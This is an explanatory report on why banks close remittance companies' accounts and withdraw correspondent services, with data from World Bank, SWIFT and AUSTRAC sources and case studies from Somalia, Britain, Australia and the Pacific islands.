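# Could a surge in AI-driven fraud lead banks to cut off remittance corridors?

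## How remittances depend on banks, and why banks drop money transfer companies

A remittance is money that a migrant sends to family or friends in another country, usually in small, regular amounts. According to the World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015), remittances help support about 700 million people, and in most national markets more than 90 percent of remittances go through money transfer operators, which are non-bank companies such as Western Union.

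Money transfer companies need bank accounts to collect their customers' money and banks to move it across borders. Since about 2011, banks have repeatedly closed such accounts, and some have left whole countries, after pressure over money laundering and terrorist financing. Regulators call this de-risking, which means ending or restricting business with a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging each one's risk. AI now makes many kinds of fraud cheaper to commit, and if more of the proceeds pass through remittance channels, banks could respond in the same way. How likely that is depends on how remittance channels work and how much a money transfer company's account is worth to its bank.

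### One $200 transfer

Suppose a woman working in Ohio uses a money transfer operator to send $200 to her mother in western Kenya. She pays in cash at a grocery shop that acts as the operator's agent, or by debit card in the operator's app. The operator checks both women's names against sanctions lists. It then instructs its payout partner in Kenya, which may be a bank, a mobile-money company or a chain of shops, to pay the mother in shillings. She often receives the money within minutes.

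The dollars move separately, and usually later. The shop deposits its takings at its own bank and passes them on to the operator's account at a US bank. Every day or so the operator orders that bank to make one large payment, covering thousands of transfers, to the payout partner's bank in Kenya. The two banks often hold no account with each other. The payment then goes through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts and makes payments for a bank in another country. The correspondent credits the Kenyan bank's dollar account, and the payout partner recovers what it paid out. (Some operators deposit money with the partner in advance, which changes the order of the steps but not the banks involved.)

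So a mother who has never had a bank account can depend on four banks. The World Bank's *The Decline in Access to Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* (2018), a study of eight countries, notes that most payment services that don't require the customer to have a bank account still rely on correspondent banking to transfer the funds. Exceptions include Argentina, where in 2015 local law meant that operators did not settle abroad through banks, and South Korea, where only banks could offer remittances.

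Any bank along the way can refuse, and the effect depends on which one does. If the sender's bank blocks her card payment, one transfer fails. If the shop's bank closes the shop's account, the operator may lose its counter in that neighbourhood. If the operator's bank closes the operator's account, every corridor the operator settles through that account stops until the operator finds another. A remittance corridor is the flow of remittances from one country to another, and the channels that carry it. If the correspondent bank stops serving the Kenyan bank, the Kenyan bank loses a route for all its dollar business, including payments for imports. If the payout partner's bank in Kenya drops the partner, the money reaches Kenya but can't be paid out in the recipient's town.

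Much of the banks' unease also comes from the way operators bundle payments. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones, including those that may finance terrorism. The operator's bank knows the operator, but it sees a single payment of perhaps half a million dollars, not the woman in Ohio. The correspondent bank is one step further away. Both rely on checks the operator made at a shop counter or in an app, and both must answer to their own regulators if a criminal payment gets through.

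### Four kinds of withdrawal

News reports tend to use "cut off" for four different events. They have different causes and they leave families with different options.

| Withdrawal | Who acts | What stops | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account closure | A bank drops a money transfer operator | That operator's settlement through that bank | Other operators, and the same operator if it finds another bank |
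| Correspondent withdrawal | A correspondent bank leaves a country's banks | Payments by that route, often in one currency | Payments through any remaining correspondent, often on worse terms |
| Corridor exit | An operator stops serving a destination | Its transfers to that country | Its other corridors, and its competitors |
| Transaction friction | A bank or operator holds, limits, checks or refuses single payments | Some transfers, for hours or for good | The service itself |

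In almost all of the eight countries a World Bank team visited in 2017, correspondent banks had told some local banks to stop serving money transfer operators. The local banks closed the operators' accounts and kept their correspondents. An operator that loses its account may have to abandon a corridor, but most try other ways to settle first. Of the 82 operators that answered a 2015 World Bank survey, 23 said that neither they nor their agents had full access to bank accounts, and 17 of those 23 were still trading. They settled through other operators, shipped cash with cash-management companies, or used personal bank accounts.

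Transaction friction is the hardest of the four to observe because the operator keeps its bank account and stays open, so surveys that count account closures miss it.

### The bank's sum

A bank that weighs an operator's account on purely commercial grounds compares what it earns with what the account may cost:

keep the account if R > M + p × F

Here R is the bank's yearly revenue from the account, M is the yearly cost of monitoring it, p is the yearly chance that the account leads to a penalty for the bank, and F is the size of that penalty. If the bank has to refund fraud victims, the refunds are added to the right-hand side.

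In an illustrative case, an operator's account brings in $120,000 a year and costs the bank $70,000 to monitor. The bank estimates a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $30 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $30,000. That leaves a margin of $20,000, and the bank keeps the account. If the chance rises to 0.2 percent, the expected penalty doubles to $60,000 and the margin falls to minus $10,000. The bank is then better off closing the account, even if the operator has done nothing different.

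The account breaks even if the chance of a penalty is about 0.17 percent a year, or one in 600. No bank can tell from its own records whether the true figure is one in 1,000 or one in 500. It has to guess, and a speech by a regulator, a rival's fine or a newspaper story can change the guess enough to reverse the decision. This limits how well the calculation describes what banks do, but it also makes the calculation useful, because it shows how a change in mood could close many accounts at once with no change in the operators' conduct. A cautious manager will also count a rare $30 million loss as worse than its average cost of $30,000, which lowers the break-even point further.

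Small operators are less profitable for banks because much of the cost of checking a customer does not shrink with the customer's size. A bank has to examine a small operator's ownership, licence and compliance programme much as it does a large one's. Suppose a small operator's account earns the bank $40,000 and costs $35,000 to monitor. Even if the bank halves its estimate of the chance of a penalty to 0.05 percent, the expected penalty is $15,000, so the bank expects to lose $10,000 on the account.

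The bank could raise its fees instead of closing the account, but an operator with thin margins may have to pass the increase on to its customers. Suppose the bank asks for an extra $30,000 a year to cover the higher risk. An operator handling 100,000 transfers a year can recover that by charging 30 cents more on each, but one handling 10,000 would need to charge $3 more, or 1.5 percent of a $200 transfer, and may lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

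The best available survey does not show banks dropping small, low-margin operators first, although this reasoning implies that they would. Among the operators that answered the World Bank in 2015, 19 of 37 small ones had lost at least one account in 2014, against 17 of 30 medium-sized ones and 9 of 15 large ones. The World Bank concluded that size, and the spending on compliance that tends to come with it, had not protected operators from losing accounts. But a large operator holds accounts at many banks, so it is more likely to lose at least one, while a small operator that loses its only account may go out of business and never answer a survey. The figures therefore do not show which operators are more likely to lose all their accounts, though they are evidence against assuming that only marginal firms are at risk.

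When one bank closes its money transfer operators' accounts, serving the sector can become unprofitable for the banks that stay. The operators apply to those banks, and a bank that has become one of the few serving the sector draws more attention from examiners and its own correspondent banks. In the illustrative case, a bank with ten such accounts earns $200,000 a year from them, and ten more would bring it to $400,000 if the risk of a penalty stayed the same. But if the extra attention raises the chance of a penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 percent on each account, the twenty accounts together lose $200,000 a year. Displaced operators also tend to send their business through operators that still have accounts, so the remaining banks see even less of who the customers are. The 2018 World Bank study reported that operators and remittance flows had become concentrated in a limited number of banks in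 some countries, and treated this as a possible risk to the system.

### How far banks have withdrawn

The longest data series on correspondent withdrawal comes from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements, has published counts from this series for 2011 to 2022 (CPMI (2023)). The number of active correspondents fell in every region over that period, by 47 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, 38 percent in Oceania, 34 percent in Africa, 30 percent in Asia and 19 percent in North America. The declines vary more among smaller groups of countries and are generally larger in dollars, the currency in which many remittances settle.

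| Sub-region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–2022 | Change for dollar payments | Relationships left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −62.6% | −76.0% | 564 |
| Polynesia | −54.0% | −65.5% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | −50.7% | 1,596 |
| Southern Asia | −38.4% | −48.0% | 3,100 |
| Eastern Africa | −38.1% | −44.2% | 2,763 |
| Western Africa | −22.5% | −29.6% | 2,216 |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | 8,709 |

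By 2022, the decline in active correspondents had slowed in some regions but had not stopped. Asia lost 5.2 percent of its correspondents in 2017 and 1.7 percent in 2022, while Africa still lost 4.2 percent in 2022.

The SWIFT figures count a bank once for every corridor it is active in, so a bank active in ten corridors counts ten times, as Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) explain in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*. They define a corridor as any pair of countries between which a payment message passes, so the figures cover trade payments as well as remittances. The figures also miss payment information that banks exchange in other ways. A country can lose correspondent banks without losing payments. Between 2011 and 2022 Albania lost 43 percent of its correspondent relationships, but the volume of its payments more than doubled. Of the two countries, only Afghanistan, which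 lost 66 percent of its relationships and 93 percent of its payment volume, looks like one that banks cut off.

SWIFT data do not show when operators' own banks close their accounts, and the main evidence on those closures is still the World Bank's 2015 survey. In 2010, 24 of the 82 operators surveyed had lost at least one account. In 2014, 45 had, and 16 of those had failed to open any new account that year. When surveyed in 2015, 38 of the 82 had been notified of upcoming closures, most of them within three months. Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States all showed signs of the problem.

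Operators chose whether to answer the survey, and those that had lost accounts had the most reason to. Only 25 of about 3,000 invited banks replied, and the World Bank called their answers statistically not significant. The survey is therefore good evidence that closures were common and spreading among established operators, but poor evidence of how common they were across the industry. The World Bank also reported that, in a companion survey on correspondent banking, more than 69 percent of the banking authorities that answered named money transfer operators and other remittance companies as the customers most affected. The same year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, noted in its *Report to the G20 on actions taken* (2015) that correspondent services had declined in almost half of the emerging and developing economies surveyed.

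### Compliance or profit

Banks, operators and governments disagree about why this happened. The operators mostly blame regulators. The World Bank asked them what reasons their banks had given for closing their accounts. Twenty-three said the bank feared that having even compliant operators' names in its computer systems would attract supervisors, and the same number said examiners had told the bank to stop serving operators altogether. Twenty-two mentioned the bank's reputation, 20 said the bank had judged that the risks outweighed the revenue, and 15 reported pressure from a correspondent bank.

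In their answers, the banks gave more weight to money. Of the 20 that served operators, 13 earned less than 1 percent of their revenue from them. The most common reasons, chosen by four banks each, were that risk outweighed revenue and that a correspondent was pressing them. Three cited enquiries from law enforcement, and three cited a lack of confidence that operators vetted their customers. Three banks had lost accounts with a correspondent because they served operators, and correspondents had asked four others to stop serving them.

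These are all stated reasons, and each side had a motive for its version. Blaming the regulator lets a bank avoid an argument with a customer about fees, and an operator looks better in public as the victim of an overzealous examiner than as an unprofitable client. Two other findings help a little. Neither banks nor operators put actual anti-money-laundering violations by operators among the top five reasons for closure, and only two of 13 governments knew of any recent enforcement action against a bank over its dealings with operators. Banks' fear of penalties was therefore common even though recorded penalties were rare. The fear could still be rational, since a rare penalty can be ruinous, but the findings mean that many operators lost accounts for reasons other than their own record.

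The case for a commercial explanation is stronger for correspondent banks. Payments in many countries grew while the number of relationships shrank, as one would expect if banks were dropping relationships that carried little business and sending more through the rest. The World Bank team found in 2018 that global banks had often dropped some banks in a country while training others, which does not fit a simple retreat from risky countries. In one case, every foreign correspondent left a prominent bank after the bank dismissed its top managers for money laundering and corruption, and the team thought the withdrawal looked justified.

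Yet the same study shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. All the bankers interviewed said that correspondent accounts had become much more expensive to maintain and needed larger volumes and fees to be profitable. One bank's cost per transaction rose from $9 to between $50 and $60 when it had to change correspondents. Compliance costs made modestly profitable relationships unprofitable. In the bank's calculation, stricter rules raise M, and a harsher enforcement climate raises p and F. The lower the revenue from an account, the smaller the rise needed to make it unprofitable. A bank that says it closed an account for lack of profit and an operator that says it lost the account to regulation may be describing the same decision.

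How much each reason contributes still matters, though. If low revenue is the main reason banks drop operators, clearer guidance from supervisors will bring few banks back, and someone will have to pay for the accounts. The five surveyed banks that did not serve operators said they would return if governments supervised operators better and regulators spelled out what they expected, but none of them had to act on that answer.

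### What the grey list requires

Much of the pressure on particular corridors comes through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and keeps two lists of countries. Its "call for action" list, or black list, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to impose countermeasures on Iran and North Korea, and to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and payments, to Myanmar. Its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", or grey list, is much longer and less severe. Countries on it have promised to fix specified weaknesses by agreed deadlines, and the FATF monitors their progress.

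In its *grey list* (2026), dated 19 June, FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries. It states that its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers, and it tells governments to ensure that remittances are "neither disrupted nor discouraged". It does ask them to take the listed weaknesses into account when they assess risk.

National law can go further, and Britain's required enhanced checks for countries on the grey list, a duty the FATF had declined to call for. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), issued in February, set out the rule then in force. British firms had to apply enhanced checks to any business relationship with a person or company established in a country on either list, and to any transaction that already required customer checks if one party was established there. A person was established where they were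 resident, so a Kenyan-born nurse living in London was not covered, but her mother in Kenya was. A Kenyan payout company was also covered.

Parliament has since removed it. Under the amended regulations, enhanced checks are mandatory only for the black list, according to ICAEW's *Parliament approves AML reform package*. Zeng, writing for the data company LSEG, dates the change to 30 June 2026 and says grey-list status still matters because firms now have to judge the risk themselves and document their reasoning. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which the Commission amended again in December 2025, adding Bolivia among others, as the lawyer Johannes Wirtz reported. In the United States, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious-activity reports and enforces anti-money-laundering rules, tells banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their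 own policies, according to the notice in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The same article reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list on 30 October. Kenya, which was added in February 2024, remained on the list.

A grey listing doesn't require banks to leave a country, and since June British banks have not had to apply enhanced checks because of one. But a listing can still make staying more expensive. If the extra reviews and paperwork for a listed destination came to $25,000 a year, the illustrative account with a $20,000 margin would lose $5,000 a year.

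## Somalia: the corridors from the United States and Britain, 2011–2016

Years of civil war destroyed Somalia's banks, and the country's central bank resumed work only in 2011. Money transfer operators, often called hawalas, did much of what banks do elsewhere. Orozco and Yansura's *Keeping the lifeline open*, a study for the charities Oxfam and Adeso based on interviews in early 2013, put remittances to Somalia at about $1.3 billion a year, including $215 million from the United States. Western companies had little or no presence there, and Somali-run firms carried most of the money. The largest, Dahabshiil, had an estimated 40 to 60 percent of the market, according to the Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector*.

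In the Ohio example, the operator's bank could reach Kenya through a correspondent bank. Somalia had no such link, so operators settled through Dubai. An operator in Minneapolis or London had its bank wire the money it had collected to a clearing house in Dubai, often the operator's own affiliate. The clearing house used the money to pay for goods that Somali traders were importing. The traders then handed cash to the operator's agents in Somalia, who had usually paid the families already.

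The transfers were quick, but the sending bank saw only a large wire to Dubai. Orozco and Yansura found that US regulators often could not trace the money any further.

### Sunrise Community Banks, December 2011

By the late 2000s most of the big US banks had stopped serving operators that sent money to Somalia, and most of the operators had moved to Franklin Bank in Minneapolis, a subsidiary of Sunrise Community Banks. In October 2011 a federal jury convicted two Somali women from Rochester, Minnesota, of sending money to al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the US government lists as a terrorist organization. About six weeks later Sunrise announced that it would close all its Somali hawala accounts by 14 December, giving the operators roughly two weeks' notice.

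David Reiling, Sunrise's chief executive, said in MPR News' *Bank to end wire transfers to hawalas; Somali community scrambles* that the bank had no part in the Rochester case. But after reading the court documents, the bank had searched its systems and found a weakness that could let someone use the bank to fund terrorism. Reiling would not describe the weakness because someone might still exploit it. He wanted a government waiver like those that aid groups working in Somalia had received, and said he would welcome official oversight of the transfers.

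No waiver came in time, and on 29 December a group of 15 operators in Minnesota stopped sending money to Somalia, MPR News reported in *Money-transfer services to Somalia close down today*. MPR mentioned no regulator's order against Sunrise, and the bank appears to have acted on its own reading of the law. Somalia was then in a famine that killed about 258,000 people.

Most of the operators that Orozco and Yansura interviewed took several weeks to several months to find another bank and resume sending money. One Minneapolis taxi driver could not send money to his wife and children for more than a month. Some customers sent money to Kenya through Western Union and then paid a second operator to take it into Somalia, which roughly doubled the cost. Others gave cash to relatives or travellers.

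The replacement banks were small, and some were in other states. One operator spent about $1,200 a month on armoured vehicles that carried its cash to banks in three states twice a week. Another paid one of its banks 25 cents for every $100 deposited, or 50 cents on a $200 transfer.

### Barclays and Dahabshiil, 2013–2014

Barclays reviewed its business with money transfer companies in late 2012 and early 2013. In May 2013 it gave 60 days' notice to about 250 customers that no longer met its criteria, about 80 of which sent remittances, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays under fire for “outrageous” remittance closures*. Hannah Gibson of the Africa Research Institute, in an article reposted by Somaliland Current, wrote instead that Barclays was dropping all but 19 of its 165 remittance clients. The EastAfrican reported that the closures also included firms serving Ghana, Nigeria, India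 and Bangladesh.

Barclays told customers in a letter, quoted in Hammond's *Somalia/money transfer*, that the decision did not reflect badly on their anti-money-laundering standards and was a "commercial decision" based on the risks of the sector. It later said publicly, in some tension with the letter, that some money service businesses lacked proper checks and could be helping criminals without knowing it. The operators replied that nobody had told them which checks were missing.

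The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks, played an indirect part. Barclays cited its report on money-laundering risks in the sector and said the authority could fine the bank if criminals used its accounts. HSBC had agreed only months earlier to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over its money-laundering controls.

The closures took effect on 30 September for most of the firms. Dahabshiil got a short extension and went to court. It argued that Barclays held a dominant position in the market for banking services to remittance companies and that closing the account would abuse that position, in breach of competition law. On 5 November Mr Justice Henderson ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial, as Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) reported.

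The judge decided only that the questions of whether Barclays was dominant and whether it had abused its position were serious enough to try, and that ending the service before trial would harm the claimants much more than continuing it would harm Barclays. Dahabshiil and two other claimants had found no comparable service at another bank, so damages paid later would not make up for the loss. Barclays was unlikely to lose money by waiting, and the claimants had promised to compensate it if it did.

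Dahabshiil could make its argument only because other banks had already left. A bank with many active rivals is not dominant, so this kind of claim can apply only to the last one or two banks in a market. That may give a bank a reason to leave early.

Barclays and Dahabshiil settled in April 2014, before trial, and Dahabshiil agreed to move its business elsewhere after a transition period. No money changed hands, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Barclays Settles Dispute With Money Transfer Company Dahabshiil* (Colchester, 2014). The injunction had delayed the closure of the account, extending 60 days' notice to most of a year.

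### Merchants Bank of California, February 2015

After Sunrise left, much of the US business moved to Merchants Bank of California, which had one office and $81 million in assets and specialised in serving money transmitters. The operators estimated that it carried 60 to 80 percent of US remittances to Somalia, which would be $11 million to $14 million a month if the total was $215 million a year.

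The regulator played a much larger part in this closure than in the other two. In 2010, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had ordered Merchants to correct its anti-money-laundering controls. In June 2014, a second order required the bank to establish more clearly where the money it wired came from and where it went. Merchants had already warned some of its Somali clients that it would close their accounts at the end of September 2014, but it reversed that decision at the deadline.

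On 27 January 2015 it wrote to all of them, this time giving them ten days' notice. According to American Banker, it told the operators that their business was too complex for it to keep serving them and still honestly comply with the OCC's order. The accounts closed on 6 February. Less than three months earlier, FinCEN had issued a statement intended to reassure banks about serving such businesses.

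The OCC denied asking for the closures. In *Money transfers cut off to Somalia* (2015), it told the Los Angeles Times that it did not encourage banks to drop whole categories of customers and had placed no restrictions on transfers to Somalia. Grovetta Gardineer, a deputy comptroller, called the situation a human tragedy that bank regulators could not solve. The compliance chief of Kaah Express, a Minneapolis operator, complained that nobody knew what the OCC wanted banks to do before they could safely hold money transfer operators' accounts.

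Later findings support the OCC's view of Merchants. In February 2017 the OCC fined the bank $1 million for violating both orders. FinCEN (2017) found that billions of dollars had passed through Merchants without effective monitoring, much of it for money services businesses that bank insiders owned or managed. The insiders had encouraged staff to process these payments without question. The OCC also banned the former chairman from banking after finding that he had recruited riskier clients between 2011 and 2014 without adequate controls (BankersOnline, *Former California banker banned and fined*).

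These findings are about the bank and are poor evidence about the dozen or so Somali operators among its clients. They do suggest that most remittances from the United States to Somalia had come to depend on one of the banks least able to monitor them. Stronger banks had turned the business away, and Merchants had sought it.

### Cash couriers and the missing figures

Degan Ali, the head of Adeso, warned of "a full-blown catastrophe", and Keith Ellison, a Minnesota congressman with many Somali constituents, called Merchants' decision catastrophic for the community. Two weeks after the accounts closed, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut* that some operators had shut branches and that Somali traders, who moved thousands of dollars at a time, were running short of cash.

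The corridor stayed open because operators replaced wire transfers to Dubai with couriers carrying cash. For *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed four operators serving Somalia. All four had lost bank accounts, two had lost every corporate account, and all four were moving money outside the banking system. Their agents took cash from customers, and armoured trucks or couriers carried it to a main office or a bank, or on to an airport. Couriers then flew it to settlement houses, often in the Gulf. Trade in imported goods completed the transfer, as before.

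Using cash couriers was legal, since US law requires travellers to declare large sums of cash but does not forbid carrying them. Couriers replaced only one step in the remittance process, so they would be a weaker substitute in countries where operators rely on local banks to pay out. Treasury officials told GAO that Somalia's difficulties could not be generalised to other countries.

Most of the 12 operators GAO interviewed, which served four countries, said they had raised fees only slightly or not at all, and had accepted lower profits or saved money elsewhere. Somali senders told GAO that they could still get money home, though some disliked having to pay in cash and carry it to the shop. The larger risks were theft and regulators' difficulty in tracing the money. Couriers also depend on flights, and operators struggled to keep money moving when the pandemic stopped flights to the Gulf,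 according to the Global Initiative, which studies organised crime.

Treasury officials told GAO that they knew of no fall in remittances to Somalia, but they had little data. The World Bank published no remittance estimates for Somalia, US banks' reports left out transfers made on behalf of operators, and customs declarations did not show which cash was remittances.

The best-known estimate, $1.3 billion a year, could not have shown a fall either, because its data predate the Sunrise closure. Orozco and Yansura assumed that 80 percent of Somali migrants sent money home, then multiplied a 2007 count of migrants by average amounts from a survey published in 2009. Oxfam was still using the result in 2015, and GAO repeated it as the estimate for that year. MFW4A's *Somalia* gives $1.4 billion for 2015, but the difference is not evidence of growth. For Britain, Orozco and Yansura's method gives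 $162 million a year, while the British government was using a World Bank figure of $500 million.

Money kept arriving, so the forecasts of a complete cut-off were wrong. But remittances could have fallen by a tenth, perhaps more, without these figures showing it. Most of the operators interviewed in 2013 said they were handling less money than before Sunrise left. They had an interest in saying so, and part of their lost business may have gone to informal channels that nobody counts. Household surveys in Somalia give a better idea of what families lost.

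### Unpriced liability and blanket closure

The banks argued that they could not put a price on the liability because they could estimate neither the chance nor the size of a penalty in this corridor. A small sum could be enough for a prosecution. In February 2013 a federal jury in San Diego convicted four Somali men, one of whom worked for a money transfer operator, in a case involving $8,000 sent to al-Shabaab. That equals forty ordinary transfers of $200, in a corridor that carried more than $200 million a year. Several banks told GAO that they feared being held responsible for an illicit payment even if they had made every required check. Ellison said to MPR News that a large bank had once told him it was leaving because it could not judge how great the risks were.

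Oxfam and the operators accused the banks of judging the destination instead of the customer. The banks' letters are the best evidence for this. One operator had received 40 letters closing or refusing accounts, and said that none mentioned any wrongdoing by his company. Barclays told its customers in writing that their standards were not the problem. Orozco and Yansura found that the Somali operators they interviewed had each lost an average of 19 accounts since the early 2000s, compared with an average of 10 for five operators serving Latin America. Some banks also closed the personal accounts of owners and agents, and in one case the account of an operator's partner in an unrelated business. Orozco and Yansura found no evidence that banks distrusted Somali-Americans as a community, and attributed the closures to a fixed idea about Somalia as a destination.

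The operators also had weaknesses. About a tenth admitted that they sometimes failed to ask familiar customers for identification, and one knew little about the agents who paid out its money in Somalia. But the critics were right that the banks did not close accounts on those grounds and that they treated careful and careless firms alike.

It is less certain that individual reviews would have saved many accounts. U.S. Bank assessed Dahabshiil individually and said in April 2013 that it expected to open accounts for it soon. But Dahabshiil was the largest and best-established operator, and two years later Merchants was still handling most of the transfers. A US regulator told Orozco and Yansura that the operators were "doing the best that they can" and that the real gap was the lack of supervision in Somalia, where nobody licensed the firms that paid out the money. Operators could not fix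 that by improving their own records.

### The Safer Corridor pilot

In October 2013, with the Barclays deadline approaching, the British government announced a pilot that would make transfers to Somalia traceable from London to the recipient. The UK Government's *Terms of Reference* allowed 12 months to develop and test it. The Department for International Development led the work, and the World Bank was to carry it out.

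In January 2015, *Detailed Recommendations to Reduce and Manage Risk at the 'Last Mile'* (Makin, Clark and Lonie, 2015) proposed a six-month trial for the Somali end of the corridor, with about 500 customers in one urban and one semi-rural location. That was equal to about 1 percent of the 48,600 Somali migrants in Britain who, by Orozco and Yansura's estimate, were sending money home.

Each recipient would register with an operator using recognised identity documents and receive a contactless card linked to a photograph and another biometric, such as a fingerprint. To collect money, the recipient would present the card and pass the biometric check on the agent's tablet. An independent body, called a trusted third party, would record every operator's transfers, inspect the agents, send in undercover customers and give each payment a risk rating. The operator, not the third party, would decide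 whether to pay, and the British bank would set its own limits.

The designers saw that operators might hide some transfers from the new body. Under their design, the bank would settle only as much money as the body had recorded, so an operator that left out a transfer would have to fund it itself.

Other problems were harder to solve. In some parts of Somalia more than half of the intended recipients had no identity documents, and the design excluded them because the banks would not accept looser requirements. The designers could not establish whether agents could safely use tablets in Somalia or would be allowed to photograph women. The Africa Research Institute objected, more fundamentally, that the plan did nothing for operators whose accounts Barclays and other banks had already closed. The government had said it would not intervene in banks' choice of customers, so even a successful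 trial would not have obliged any bank to reopen an account.

In March 2015 the Treasury minister Andrea Leadsom told Parliament that the World Bank was revising the pilot's design after consulting banks, operators and regulators, and that procurement should begin soon after April. By October the government had dropped the pilot without running it. The government explained in its *UK–Somalia Safer Corridor Initiative* (2015) that the pilot had been a last resort in case the corridor collapsed, that money had continued to flow, and that intervening could have unsettled the market.

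That explanation fits the evidence that money was still getting through, but the government had originally planned to build and test the pilot within a year, whether or not the corridor collapsed. Delay and a difficult design probably mattered at least as much as the market's resilience.

In place of the pilot the government continued with a broader "initiative". The work it had completed by October 2015 was mostly in Britain.

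| Stage | What worried the banks | What had been done by October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Operators' checks on customers | New guidance for banks and operators; compliance visits more than doubled, to 1,400 in 2014; workshops run by the National Crime Agency |
| Dubai | Settlement through trade, which banks could not see | An official visit to watch one operator's checks |
| Somalia | No supervision of operators, and few identity documents | Fieldwork and the study of recipient registration, but no registration |

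The World Bank made more progress in Somalia. In June 2016, after almost two years of negotiation, it appointed the company Abyrint to inspect money transfer businesses alongside staff from the Central Bank of Somalia. The World Bank's account, *Dealing with de-risking*, describes the appointment as a fallback in case the last open channel closed, and as a way to reassure foreign banks.

In Britain, Somali remittance operators regained bank accounts slowly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Anti-Tribalism Movement, a British charity, reported that many still could not open accounts and so could not accept remittances online.

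## The Pacific islands: bank withdrawal and a public rescue, 2014–2026

The British government dropped its Somali pilot after money kept flowing without it. In the Pacific islands, governments and the World Bank have set aside public money to hire a correspondent bank in case a country loses its last private one. They were still discussing providers in July 2026.

### Small volumes and few banks

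The World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024) covers eight countries, ranging from Tuvalu, with 11,300 people, to Fiji, with 930,000. About 94 percent of Pacific emigrants live in the United States, New Zealand or Australia, according to the same paper, so the corridors depend on a few sending countries and their banks. Some of the islands rely on remittances more than almost anywhere else in the world.

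| Country | Remittances as a share of GDP | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| Tonga | 43% | Own |
| Samoa | 30% | Own |
| Vanuatu | 21% | Own |
| Marshall Islands | 13% | US dollar |
| Fiji | 9% | Own |
| Kiribati | 6% | Australian dollar |
| Tuvalu | 4% | Australian dollar |

Tuvalu's low figure doesn't make it safe, because correspondent banks also handle payments for imports, tourism and disaster aid. Natural disasters cost the region 2 to 5 percent of GDP in an average year.

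The fixed cost of checking a customer is a burden for small island banks, as it is for small money transfer operators. The World Bank's 2018 study, which covered Samoa and Tonga, put the typical questionnaire for a correspondent account at about 90 pages, and correspondents commonly visit the bank as well. In a large country, the correspondent can recover the cost by selling the local bank other services. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) notes that small countries offer fewer chances to do this.

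The usual way of scoring risk also works against small places. The FATF defines risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Crime in the islands is mostly low, but their controls are weak, which raises the vulnerability score. Assessors also often treat financing terrorism with $100 as seriously as financing it with $1 million. A country with little crime can therefore be labelled high-risk, according to the Pacific Islands Forum's *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (2023), a study that World Bank staff and consultants wrote for the region's intergovernmental body.

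### The Australian and New Zealand closures

Banks in Australia closed at least 719 accounts belonging to remittance businesses between January 2014 and April 2015, according to *Bank de-risking of remittance businesses* (2015), a report by AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that enforces anti-money-laundering rules. AUSTRAC also found that 21 banks sent transfers abroad for such businesses between January 2014 and March 2015, but only 14 did so in the following quarter. That comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because the fifteen-month period includes banks that sent such transfers only occasionally.

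AUSTRAC counted accounts, so the number of operators affected is less certain. Australia had 538 independent operators and 84 networks, whose 5,332 affiliates were mostly small businesses acting as agents. The five largest networks told AUSTRAC that about 137 of their almost 5,000 affiliates had lost accounts, and that two of the networks had lost their own accounts. Many found another bank, and a few affiliates stopped trading. Most of the other closures probably affected independent operators and smaller networks. Some banks refused accounts only for the remittance business, and almost 1,700 registered operators could keep an account for something else, such as a grocery shop.

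By August 2015 neither the number nor the value of transfers through the sector had changed significantly. AUSTRAC thought customers had moved to other operators, or that the firms that lost accounts were small or had found new banks. Nine of the 12 destination countries it examined were receiving more money than before, and three were receiving less.

The closures seem to have affected the Pacific less than other regions. Australian banks and the large networks carried more than 90 percent of the money sent to six Pacific countries, and the few independent operators serving those countries mostly kept operating. In the Philippines corridor, the number of independent operators fell from 32–39 a month in 2014 to 24–31 in early 2015. AUSTRAC attributed part of that decline to the banks.

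AUSTRAC's totals don't measure what customers paid to send money. The networks reported higher costs and fewer outlets, but a family that paid more to send the same sum would not have changed the totals.

In New Zealand the scale of the closures is less clear. The central bank warned on 28 January 2015 that the law required banks to manage risk in a measured way and did not justify blanket closures, according to FXcompared's *MSB Financial Access in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand*.

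AUSTRAC reported that banks closed the accounts because of concerns about reputation, money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions, and in some cases because of demands from foreign correspondent banks. Ooi and Buckley argue that Australia's anti-money-laundering regime unintentionally encouraged the closures. The best-known Australian penalties came too late to have caused them. Commonwealth Bank agreed to pay A$700 million in 2018, and Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion in 2020, partly for failing to report millions of international transfers properly. In 2014 the obvious warning to banks was still HSBC's settlement in the United States.

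The later penalties help explain why Australian banks remained cautious. AUSTRAC, which brought both cases, also wanted banks to judge operators individually. AUSTRAC (2021) warned that remittance companies were losing accounts disproportionately and that services Australian banks had made possible in the Pacific were at risk.

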